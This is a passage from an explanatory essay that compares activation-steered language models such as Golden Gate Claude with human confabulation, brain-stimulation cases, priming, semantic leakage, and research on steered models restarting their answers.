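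### False reasons without amnesia

People with good memories also give false reasons for what they do. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed him two pictures at once. A chicken claw went to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene went to the right half. He then chose matching pictures from a set, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

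The information about the snow couldn't reach the half of the brain that produced the explanation, so the patient built a reason from what that half had received, the claw and the two chosen pictures. Golden Gate Claude's reason for naming a pelican after the bridge looks similar, because it links two things already in the conversation. However, the split-brain case is a demonstration with one patient, so it doesn't show how often people confabulate this way. The steered model also has no such disconnection, because the push passes through the same residual stream that produces the explanation.

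In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that healthy people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third said the word pairs had probably had an effect, but the number who said so bore little relation to the number who had been influenced.

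In another experiment, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson explain these answers by shared ideas about what usually causes what. People pick a cause that sounds plausible, and they are right when the real cause happens to sound plausible too. In a study that supports this, 152 students read versions of a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some versions included a description of a baby's messy crib, and 86 per cent of the students who read it said it had increased the passage's emotional impact, but leaving it out made no measurable difference. Students who hadn't read the description made almost the same wrong prediction about its effect, so an outsider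 could have guessed most of what the readers reported.

A researcher could run a similar test on steering by asking an unsteered model why someone might call a pelican "Golden Gate" and comparing its reasons with those of the steered model. If the reasons matched, the name alone would be enough to explain them, though the steering might still have influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants'. Critics objected that some of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of one showed people did have some access to the causes of their behavior. The experiments show that it is easy to get healthy people to give false reasons, but not how often people do so in everyday life.

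*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to show that an individual explanation is false. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked the person to explain their choice.

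Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting every sign of detection, including remarks in later interviews, raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Participants were no better at detecting swaps when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people cited features that only the face they hadn't chosen had, which can't have been reasons for the original choice. Others described the face they had picked, so they retained some trace of the real choice. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

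Claude models did better than this in the forced-word experiment, since they usually called the word an accident unless researchers had injected a matching concept. But their task was easier, because a random word such as "bread" clearly didn't fit the sentence, while either face in a pair was a reasonable choice.

### Electrical stimulation of the brain

Before removing brain tissue that causes epileptic seizures, surgeons often stimulate nearby areas to find out what they do. In 1998, the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that this stimulation made a patient called A.K. laugh. She was 16, and the team stimulated 85 sites on her brain, according to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*. The sites that made her laugh were within an area the size of a postage stamp, which Discover's *The Biology of . . . Humor* places in the left frontal lobe.

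A.K. also felt amused, and she gave a different reason each time. She said a picture of a horse was funny, or that the people standing around her were. A weak current made her smile, and a stronger one made her laugh.

A.K.'s case resembles steering in several ways. The disturbance came from outside, and its effect grew with the strength of the current and ended when the current stopped. She went on speaking normally and gave reasons that suited whatever was in front of her. She presumably knew that the doctors were stimulating her brain, but she still attributed her amusement to the horse. The cases differ in that her amusement was real and she was wrong only about its cause, whereas in the pelican example the model's description of the bird is also false.

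Other patients have had similar experiences. *Laughter with mirth elicited by stimulation of the right mesial frontal region* describes a patient who laughed and felt amused each time the current reached a certain strength. Emory University (2019) reports that stimulating the cingulum, a bundle of nerve fibres deep in the brain, improved patients' mood and, at higher currents, made them laugh. One of them was tested during the stimulation and did normally on attention and language, but less well at recalling a word list after a delay.

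Stimulation can make people laugh without feeling amused. *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth* (Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient who smiled on one side of the face at low voltages, then on both sides, and laughed without being amused. *Pseudobulbar laughter as a levodopa off phenomenon* describes a man with Parkinson's disease who said his fits of laughter were uncontrollable and free of mirth. Stimulation through implanted electrodes made the fits worse, but he had also had them before the operation, so stimulation wasn't their only cause. *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 review, reports that patients with implanted electrodes felt amused when stimulation made them laugh but didn't feel sad when it made them cry.

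Studies of movement show more clearly when people claim an effect as their own. Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a paper on intentional action, summarises related work on other motor areas.

| Area stimulated | What the body did | What patients reported |
|---|---|---|
| Right inferior parietal cortex, weaker current | Nothing | A strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot |
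| Parietal cortex, stronger current | Nothing, with no muscle activity | That they had moved |
| Premotor cortex | Mouth and limbs moved | That they had not moved |
| Supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas | Moved in some cases | That the movement was their own |
| Primary motor cortex | Moved | In some cases, that someone else had imposed the movement |

When the Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move by stimulating the motor cortex, they told him that he had caused the movement and they hadn't. Brain stimulation therefore doesn't always lead to confabulation, even when the person is awake and can see the result.

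These cases suggest that people accept an effect as their own when the stimulation also produces the feeling or intention that normally comes with it. A.K. felt amused, so she looked for something amusing, whereas Penfield's patients saw a hand move without having felt any wish to move it. This inference rests on a few patients in different studies, and exceptions are likely. But it matches the forced-word experiment, in which the model tended to claim a word as its own only if the activations before it already contained the matching concept.

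Some of the closest parallels come from *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) by Delgado, a physiologist who implanted electrodes in animals and people. A current of 0.6 milliamperes made a cat bend its right foreleg slightly, but had no visible effect while the cat was jumping off a table. A current of 1.8 milliamperes bent the leg in mid-air and spoiled the landing. The cat's ongoing movement could override a weak current but not a strong one, much as many examples in a prompt can outweigh a moderate push on a language model.

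The evoked behaviour could also adapt to the surroundings. Stimulation at one site made anaesthetised cats lick at nothing, but an awake cat looked for something to lick, such as food, its own fur or the experimenter's hand, and followed the hand if it moved away.

The same book describes a patient who turned his head and body as if he were searching for something whenever the current was on. He thought the movement was spontaneous and always gave a reason for it, such as looking for his slippers or having heard a noise. Delgado couldn't tell whether the patient made up the reason after moving, or whether the current had caused a false perception, such as a noise, that made him move. Similarly, a steered model may invent reasons for a word after writing it, or the push may first distort how later layers interpret the question.

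Nearly all these reports describe one or a few patients, and doctors are more likely to publish a striking response than a dull one. Like the screenshots of Golden Gate Claude, the reports show that the effect exists but not how often it occurs.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Language stays intact in most of these cases, partly because researchers selected for it. Schnider and colleagues excluded patients with aphasia, a loss of language, who couldn't have done the tests. Researchers who study steering also leave out steering strengths that make the text incoherent. But language survives for different reasons in the brain and in a transformer. In the brain, it depends partly on areas that the injury or the current didn't reach. A transformer carries grammar and subject matter in the same residual stream, and grammar survives mainly because ungrammatical words start with very low probabilities.

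The comparison holds fairly well for causes outside awareness, at least if "awareness" means only what a person or model can report. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right didn't know that position had influenced them. Golden Gate Claude's explanations likewise left out the clamp, and nothing in its input mentioned it. But leaving a cause out of an explanation doesn't prove that a person or model has no information about it. When Johansson and colleagues secretly reversed people's choices between two faces, some people still gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally picked.

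Provoked confabulations are answers to questions, but the woman with the suitcase acted on her false beliefs without being asked anything. A chatbot normally writes only in reply to a message, so a transcript can't show whether it would confabulate unprompted. People also readily decline to answer some questions. Nisbett and Wilson point out that someone who has just given their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they remembered it, and admits this. Most of the amnesic patients answered few or none of the fake questions. Language models have often been trained in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A steered model may therefore be ready to explain itself because of its ordinary training, and the push may determine only what it says.

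The comparison is weakest on impaired checking. The strategic retrieval account and Schnider's theory both attribute confabulation to damage to a process that normally rejects false or irrelevant memories. Steering removes no part of the model, and the original behaviour returns once the push stops. Steering could still interfere with checking while it lasts, for example by weakening a model's tendency to say "I don't know", but this is speculative for ordinary concept vectors. Brain stimulation and the L-dopa experiment are closer comparisons because their effects are temporary. But an electrode affects all the tissue around its tip and L-dopa affects many parts of the brain, while a concept vector changes activations along one chosen direction, usually at every token.

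Language models also lack the autobiographical memory that supplies most of the content of amnesic patients' confabulations. Schnider (2003) notes that patients' stories always contain elements of true events, even when they seem invented. The woman with the suitcase had once had small children to feed. Claude 3 Sonnet had no past as a bridge to confuse with the present. It had learned about the bridge from text, as people learn fairy tales, so its false claims are more like errors in retelling a fairy tale than false memories of one's own life.

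### A dementia interview with Golden Gate Claude

UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a post from the University of California, San Francisco, describes an informal exercise that applied the clinical comparison directly. The post's author collected Golden Gate Claude's answers from their own chats and from social media, presented them to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, and asked for a diagnosis.

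Claude 3 Opus listed confabulation, lack of insight, preserved grammar and fluency, and perseveration (repeating a response when it no longer fits). It also listed semantic paraphasias (using a wrong word with a related meaning). It suggested two types of frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases that damage the frontal and temporal lobes. One type mainly affects behaviour, and the other mainly affects knowledge of what words mean.

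The list is a fair description of the transcripts, and perseveration is arguably a better word than confabulation for the constant return to the bridge. But the exercise provides almost no evidence about mechanisms. The prompt had already told the model that the patient had dementia, and the author had picked the examples by hand. Nobody compared the transcripts with ordinary Claude transcripts or with real patients, and no neurologist judged the text without knowing its source. The attempt to present the text as a human patient's also failed, because the report says that the patient has trouble recognising "their own identity as an AI".

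The diagnosis partly agrees with medical knowledge. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* reports that confabulation is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. But a model trained on medical writing could match a list of symptoms to a disease even if confabulation in language models and in patients had no common cause.

### Confabulation or hallucination?

Some researchers would like to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation" as the general word for false statements by language models. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a model that answers a factual question from its training isn't perceiving anything. "Confabulation" seems to fit better because it concerns what someone says. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI, and notes that people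 commonly say "hallucination".

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because they think the terms wrongly suggest that a model is normally trying to describe the world and sometimes fails. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Their argument is a useful warning against reading too much sincerity into a model. But it applies to steered and unsteered answers alike, so it can't explain why the same model describes its physical form correctly without the clamp and falsely with it.

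Technical uses of "confabulation" are no more settled. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning the model may answer differently when asked the same question again. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist however the question is rephrased. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Claude 3 Sonnet's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge fits neither definition well. It probably wasn't arbitrary, because the clamp favoured the same error every time, and it didn't come from missing knowledge.

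## Does priming explain why the concept turns up in unrelated answers?

Priming occurs when encountering one idea makes related ideas easier to retrieve or more likely to come up. In a steered model, it explains which related ideas appear along with the pushed concept, and why the concept appears mostly where many different words would fit. But priming in people is usually weak and brief, whereas a push can be strong and constant. Priming alone also doesn't explain the reasons the model invents.

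Psychologists have used the word "priming" for some of the most reliable findings in their field, and also for findings that disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments.

### Faster recognition of related words

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters at a time. The students pressed one key if both strings were real words and another if not. They took 855 milliseconds on average to accept associated words, such as "bread" and "butter", and 940 milliseconds for unassociated ones, such as "bread" and "doctor". Another 12 students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both non-words), and they were 117 milliseconds faster on associated words (1,055 against 1,172). The groups were small, but 11 of the 12 students in the first experiment were more than 30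 milliseconds faster on associated words, although the task didn't require them to think about meaning.

Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus proposed the best-known explanation in 1975. In their theory, memory is a network of concepts joined by links of different strengths. Reading "bread" activates that concept, and activation spreads along the links to "butter" and, more weakly, to concepts further away. Activation from several sources adds up, and it fades with time or when the person turns to something else. Koriat (1981) lists other findings that psychologists have explained in this way, including people's tendency in memory tests to "recognise" words that are merely related to the ones they saw.

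Other theories treat a concept as a pattern of features, with no links between concepts. In these theories, "dog" makes "cat" easier to process because the two patterns share features such as fur and claws. This is closer to how researchers describe concepts in a language model, as directions that partly overlap.

In 1977, James Neely separated automatic priming from the effect of expectation. He told people that after the word "body" they would usually see a part of a building, such as "door". When the next word followed within a quarter of a second, "body" still helped them recognize "heart" faster, though they weren't expecting it, and didn't help with "door". With 700 milliseconds or more between the words, they recognized "door" faster and "heart" more slowly than after a neutral row of Xs. Automatic priming is fast and doesn't depend on what the task makes relevant, but within a second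 a person's expectations can override it. Steering resembles automatic priming, except that the push doesn't fade.

### Remembering a word that was not on the list

Word lists can produce errors that are closer to false statements than a faster key press is. In 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived a method that James Deese had devised in the 1950s. People hear a list of words associated with "sleep", such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", but not "sleep" itself. Participants recalled the missing word 40 per cent of the time with 12-word lists, and 55 per cent of the time with a larger set of 15-word lists. In a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard, and they often said that they specifically remembered hearing the missing words.

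Miller and Wolford (1999) call the method reliable and easy to use, though the lists vary widely in how well they work. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. With the most effective lists, at least 60 per cent of participants recalled the missing word, but with the list for "king" only about 10 per cent did.

Roediger and McDermott's explanation has two parts, activation and monitoring. Each word on the list activates "sleep" a little, and the effect adds up until "sleep" is about as active as a word the person heard. When recalling the list, the person has to judge whether "sleep" comes to mind because it was on the list or because the other words suggested it. False recall happens when the person judges wrongly.

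Good evidence supports both parts. Roediger and colleagues later compared 55 lists and found that the best predictor of false recall was how strongly the listed words bring the missing word to mind (a correlation of 0.73). Lists that people remembered accurately produced fewer false memories, presumably because a clear memory of the real words helps with the check. McDermott and Jason Watson varied how long each word stayed on the screen. False recall rose as the time increased from 20 to 250 milliseconds, then fell at longer times, as one would expect if activation builds up faster than the details needed for checking. Warning people about the trick before they hear the list reduces false recall but doesn't eliminate it.

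Miller and Wolford are sceptical about how much of this is false memory. They argue that people may demand less evidence before accepting a word that fits the theme of the list. That would also be a failure of checking, but a more deliberate one. This explanation fits recognition more easily than recall, in which people have to produce the missing word themselves.

Unlike amnesic patients, who may confuse the sources of their memories because of an injury, Roediger and McDermott's participants were healthy students. In their experiments, enough activation got a false item past a check that normally works. Steering also leaves the rest of the model intact, so a strong push might get past whatever checks the model has without disabling them.

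The parallel is weaker for content. People who hear "bed, rest, awake" may falsely recall "sleep" because it fits the list well enough to pass their check. They don't recall an unrelated word like "bridge." Golden Gate Claude, however, put a bridge into a pretzel recipe, where even a lenient check for relevance should have caught it.

### Social priming and its failed replications

In the 1990s, social psychologists began reporting that incidental words and images could change how people behave. In a 1996 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words linked to old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". These students then walked down a corridor more slowly than students who had seen neutral words.

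Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this in 2012 with 120 people, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no difference in walking speed. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking, and only those experimenters' participants slowed down. Other priming results also failed to replicate. A 1998 study had reported that people do better at trivia after thinking about professors, but when 23 laboratories tested this on 4,493 people, the difference was 0.14 percentage points. In a project with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants, a picture of money had no effect on people's political and economic attitudes. A 2016 meta-analysis found a modest average effect of words on behaviour, but such averages are hard to trust because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

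Semantic priming and the false-memory lists have a much better record. In 2018, Rolf Zwaan and colleagues replicated both online, even with people who had already taken part in the same experiment. A comparison between steering and priming should therefore rest on word recognition and word lists, not on research into walking speed. Papers on language models don't always distinguish between these kinds of evidence. In the Google DeepMind study *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues cite Doyen's failed replication alongside Meyer and Schvaneveldt when they define priming.

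### Semantic leakage

Something like semantic priming occurs in language models without any steering. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". When a prompt said that a man liked koalas, the completion gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. They call this semantic leakage, meaning that a detail in the prompt influences a part of the answer that it should have no bearing on.

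To measure leakage, the researchers wrote 109 prompts and paired each with a control that left out the detail, such as "His favorite food is". The leak rate is the share of pairs in which the answer to the prompt with the detail is closer in meaning to that detail, such as "koalas", than the control answer is. Ties count as half, so the rate would be 50 per cent without leakage. Across 13 GPT and Llama models, it ranged from 61 to 86 per cent, depending on the model and on the software that measured similarity. Judgments by two people who didn't know the purpose of the study gave an average rate of 67 per cent for a large Llama model, slightly below the automatic scores. The leak rate measures how often answers shift towards the detail, not how far, so a rate of 75 per cent doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers mention something as striking as eucalyptus.

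Leakage also occurred in longer texts. A story about a child called Coral was full of seashells and dolphins, and a request for a recipe to cook in a blue pan produced one for blueberry pancakes. Llama models further trained as assistants leaked more than the versions without that training. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards specific answers over generic ones.

Some leaks came from a meaning that a word didn't have in the prompt. After a sentence in which a project gets the green light, GPT-3.5 described an envelope as bright green. People do something similar, but only for a moment. In 1979, David Swinney found that hearing "bugs" in a story about insects also primed words about spying, but that this effect was gone about a second later. A transformer can use every earlier token while the text fits in its input, so an irrelevant meaning doesn't have to fade.

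*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether models leak because they are building a profile of a person, since someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a school bus. Its 246 test prompts gave the detail to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

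They then asked about the gender of an unnamed person near something stereotypically male or female. For concepts associated with women, such as a cosmetics store, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent when the person only walked past. Averaged over 124 concepts, the shift from a concept in the background was 73 per cent as large as the shift when the person engaged with it, for example by shopping at the store. In four models without assistant training, they measured the probability that the next word would be "she" or "he". A background concept moved the log-odds towards the stereotype by 0.66, and one the person engaged with moved them by 0.81.

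Chen and colleagues conclude that a concept influences the answer simply by being present, and their results count strongly against the idea of a profile. But neighbouring sentences in ordinary writing are usually related, so a model trained on such writing has some reason to connect Henry's koalas with Michael's dinner. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) similarly suggests that leakage may help keep a text coherent. This reasoning doesn't apply to steering, because the prompt contains no sentence about a bridge for the model to connect with anything.

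### Where a concept has room to appear

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret. None of the stories contained the secret word, but for five of the seven models the second copy was right 64 to 79 per cent of the time. One story written with the secret "lighthouse" had an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

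The amount of leakage depended on the kind of text. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models tended to tell the same stock jokes whatever the secret word was. Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Longer jokes leaked in most models, while five-paragraph essays leaked clearly in only one of the five models tested on them. Holtzman and West suggest that a story leaves many choices open, such as the setting and the hero's name, so a slight preference can decide between options that are about equally likely. The same reasoning explains why pushing a concept changes nouns the model can choose freely long before it disturbs verbs. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, but one with 70 billion showed strong leakage, perhaps because larger models have more varied stories to choose from.

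The topic still influenced the stories when models were told more strongly to avoid it. Asked to hide "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives too fast. For most models, the guesser now picked the wrong story so often that reversing its choices recovered much of the signal. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect in models told to suppress a concept. They largely avoided naming it, but their text was closer to it in meaning than text from prompts that never mentioned it.

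The prompt presents a secret word as important, however, so the effect is probably stronger than ordinary priming by an incidental detail. Telling a model to focus on a decoy word partly moved the leakage to the decoy, which suggests that emphasis matters.

Other work finds that context has less influence. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), a test of whether models adapt to earlier material without instructions, describes current models as repeating keywords without "true thematic priming". Its tasks put distracting material between the theme and the response, which may weaken the effect. As a general claim about models, that description is hard to reconcile with a lighthouse story that never uses the word "lighthouse". The effect also varies between models. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026), researchers varied the numbers in a prompt before asking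 for guests for a dinner party. Claude Haiku 4.5's guest lists hardly changed, while Claude Opus 4.6's shifted towards authoritarian and morally complex figures when the numbers had strong associations.

Text in a prompt also primes wording and grammar, not only subject matter. In *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), all seven models echoed the vocabulary and meaning of an earlier sentence and, to a smaller extent, its grammar, such as the choice between "gave Mary the book" and "gave the book to Mary". A concept vector computed by comparing averages leaves out most of a sentence's wording and structure.

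### Newly learned facts

Sun and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns one odd text through further training. They used 1,320 texts, ranging from true facts to random words, each with one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. One text about hurricanes ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers added each text to 20 to 40 consecutive batches of training data, in a separate experiment for each, and then tested the model on unrelated prompts from the same theme. Their measure was

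priming score = average over test prompts of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

After learning the hurricane text, the model also applied "vermilion" to sand and human skin. It described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

The best predictor of this effect was how surprising the keyword had been in its own text before training. Learning the text made the keyword turn up elsewhere if its probability had been below about one in a thousand, but had little effect otherwise. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism. Surprising texts might cause more priming because learning them requires a bigger change to the model, but learning and priming increased together only in PaLM 2, not in Gemma or Llama.

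Two methods reduced the effect without preventing the model from learning the text. The first was to rewrite the texts that caused the most priming so that they led up to the keyword gradually. This cut the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in the other models. The second was to discard the largest 8 per cent of the changes to the weights, which cut the score by 96 per cent in PaLM 2.

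Training on a new fact resembles steering more closely than a mention in the prompt does, because it changes how the model responds to every later question and the source of the change doesn't appear in the input. In the Bayesian account, training acts more like a change in the prior than like evidence. These experiments also show a word displacing knowledge the model already had. Most leakage experiments can't show this, because they ask about things like an invented man's favourite food, where no answer is false.

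But the effect on "vermilion" was much weaker when a prompt asked about countries or jobs than when it asked about colours, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge turned up in answers on unrelated subjects. The two effects may differ only in strength. "Vermilion" presumably starts with a tiny probability where the text calls for a job, as "bridge" does where it calls for a verb, so a modest boost isn't enough to make it appear.

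### How well priming fits steering

Golden Gate Claude's answers mentioned fog, tolls, cars and suspension cables along with the bridge, as priming would predict. The spreading-activation theory describes this result well but probably doesn't explain its cause. Theories based on shared features are a better match. The model's directions for "bridge" and "fog" may already overlap, and a vector that favours texts about the bridge will favour "fog" too, so activation doesn't have to spread from one concept to the other while the model runs. A direct test would compare the words that intrude under steering with the words people name when asked what the concept brings to mind.

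We can roughly compare the strength of these effects by their changes in log-odds. The table includes results for the American students who memorised pairs such as "ocean–moon" before naming a detergent, and for the test in which researchers added features for Michael Jordan to a made-up basketball player.

| Influence | Probability before and after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised word pairs, on people's answers | 10% → 20% | 0.8 |
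| Female-associated concept in the background, on "female" answers from models | 14% → 35% | 1.2 |
| Michael Jordan features at twice their normal strength, on "basketball" | 3.4% → 12.5% | 1.4 |
| A push of 7 in the worked example, on "bridge" | 0.1% → 52% | 7.0 |

The table suggests that a weak push is about as strong as priming, though the measures differ too much for small gaps to mean anything, and the last row is an illustration, not a measurement. A stronger push can make a very unlikely word the most likely one, which a single mention rarely does. The nearest human equivalent is the false-memory lists, which need a dozen or more associates of the same word.

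In people, a single word primes others only for a short time, and the next few words compete with it, whereas a push usually stays on for the whole answer. Each intrusion also remains in the text, where it can influence later sentences as any earlier text can. Priming may therefore add to the effect of steering even if it didn't cause the first intrusion.

Priming doesn't explain why a model justifies the intruding word. The students who named Tide didn't get their reasons from the word pairs. Most answers in the leakage experiments contain no reasons, but GPT-3.5 wrote, without any steering, that the envelope was bright green "to match the theme of the project". This is an invented reason for a leaked word, much like the pelican's suspension cables. It fits Lindsey's finding that Claude was more likely to defend a forced word if the matching concept had been active beforehand, because the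 prompt has already activated the concept behind a leaked word.

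## When does a steered model return to the question?

In rare cases, a steered model stops in the middle of an answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and starts again on the actual question while the steering is still on. This is directly relevant to confabulation because several theories attribute the human form to a check that fails to reject false or irrelevant material, and a model that abandons its own off-topic text must have a check of some kind.

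### Restarts in five models

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models and three Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 38 "explain how" questions on subjects such as quadratic equations and folding a fitted sheet. As the model wrote, the researchers added a randomly chosen sparse autoencoder feature at every token. They excluded features that were already active on normal answers to the question and those with abstract labels, so the added concept was usually concrete and unrelated to the question.

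The researchers tuned the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over. It then scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the pushed concept.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8 per cent of all steered answers, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2 per cent of answers and improved in fewer than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so the questions alone don't cause restarts. Sparse autoencoders aren't necessary either, since steering with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave an improvement rate of 3.6 per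 cent, though from only 278 answers.

In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 how to calculate probability while pushing a feature for positions of the human body. *Endogenous Steering Resistance* (Hodgeson, 2026), a summary from the company behind the study, quotes the start of the answer, which claimed that the method varies "depending on the position of the bodies". The model went on to list standing, sitting and lying down, then produced "Wait, I made a mistake!" and a mostly sound explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

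The second attempt was not completely free of the distraction, contrary to Hodgeson's description. It contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes from one material to another. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the reference to the push, although the connection between body positions and optics is far from obvious.

The judge counted only explicit restarts and gave no credit when a model drifted back to the question without comment, so these figures may understate how often smaller models recover. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. A person who hadn't seen its ratings gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that it had rated 8 or more for recovery.

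### Noticing the text or noticing the push

The model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations, which some Claude models can do before they have written anything. It might also restart because it reads its own text and finds it off-topic. To distinguish between these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers, placed them at the start of an answer by the same model, and let the model continue without steering.

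When the model continued an off-topic opening without steering, it restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent when it answered the same questions under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering. The gap between the two rates may be somewhat exaggerated because, to get long off-topic openings, the researchers left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early.

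The difference in how well the corrections worked is more reliable. Without steering, about 95 per cent of corrections improved the answer. With steering, only about half did, which matches the main experiment. The comparison with human confabulation left open whether steering interferes with checking. These results suggest that it does, at least with the repair needed after the model notices an error.

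The check is weak even without a push. With up to 2,000 characters of irrelevant text in front of it, the unsteered model announced no restart in more than 86 per cent of cases. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, offers a likely reason. He gave 14 models without special reasoning training the same errors in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer so far, and calculated

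blind spot = 1 − (share of right answers when the error is the model's own ÷ share when it is the user's)

The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent, meaning the models reached the right answer only about a third as often when the error was in their own text as when it was in text from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models could correct many of these errors but usually didn't start to. GPT-4 showed a similar gap in the snowballing experiments.

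### Staying on the subject afterwards

After a restart, the model still has to write the rest of the answer against the push. The on-topic words it has just written should help. McKenzie and colleagues measured how much, using 447 successful restarts and a simpler relevance score:

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with nothing written in advance | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage from an unsteered answer | 30.4 |
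| The steered model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The supplied passage, which was as long as the model's own corrected text, raised the score by about 22 points. The model's own correction raised it by about 46, so on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the recovery. The researchers suggest several explanations for the other half. A correction written in response to a particular error may be better context than a general passage on the subject. Restarting may also activate other mechanisms, or the model may somehow use the push itself to identify what to suppress.

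Selection could also explain some of the difference. The 447 cases were all successes by definition, whereas the continuations of the supplied passage were new attempts that could succeed or fail, so some difference would appear even if restarting had no special effect. A fairer test would keep each restart phrase, regenerate the rest of the answer several times under the same push, and score all the results.

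### What makes restarts more or less common

The researchers also looked for features involved in restarting. They took normal answers to the 38 questions, shuffled them so that each answer followed the wrong question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. They then set all 26 to zero while Llama 3.3 answered under steering. In a separate experiment, they left the features alone and instructed the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic.

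| Condition, all under steering | Answers with a restart | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 associated features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt asks for self-monitoring | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the features reduced successful restarts by about a quarter, while removing random features with similar activity had no such effect, so the features contribute to restarting. Some have labels such as hesitation and uncertainty, while others concern formatting or the acknowledgments in academic papers. About half weren't clearly more active on mismatched answers. Removing the features also lowered the improvement rate on 20 new questions from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, but with about 240 answers in each condition, that is a difference of around three answers.

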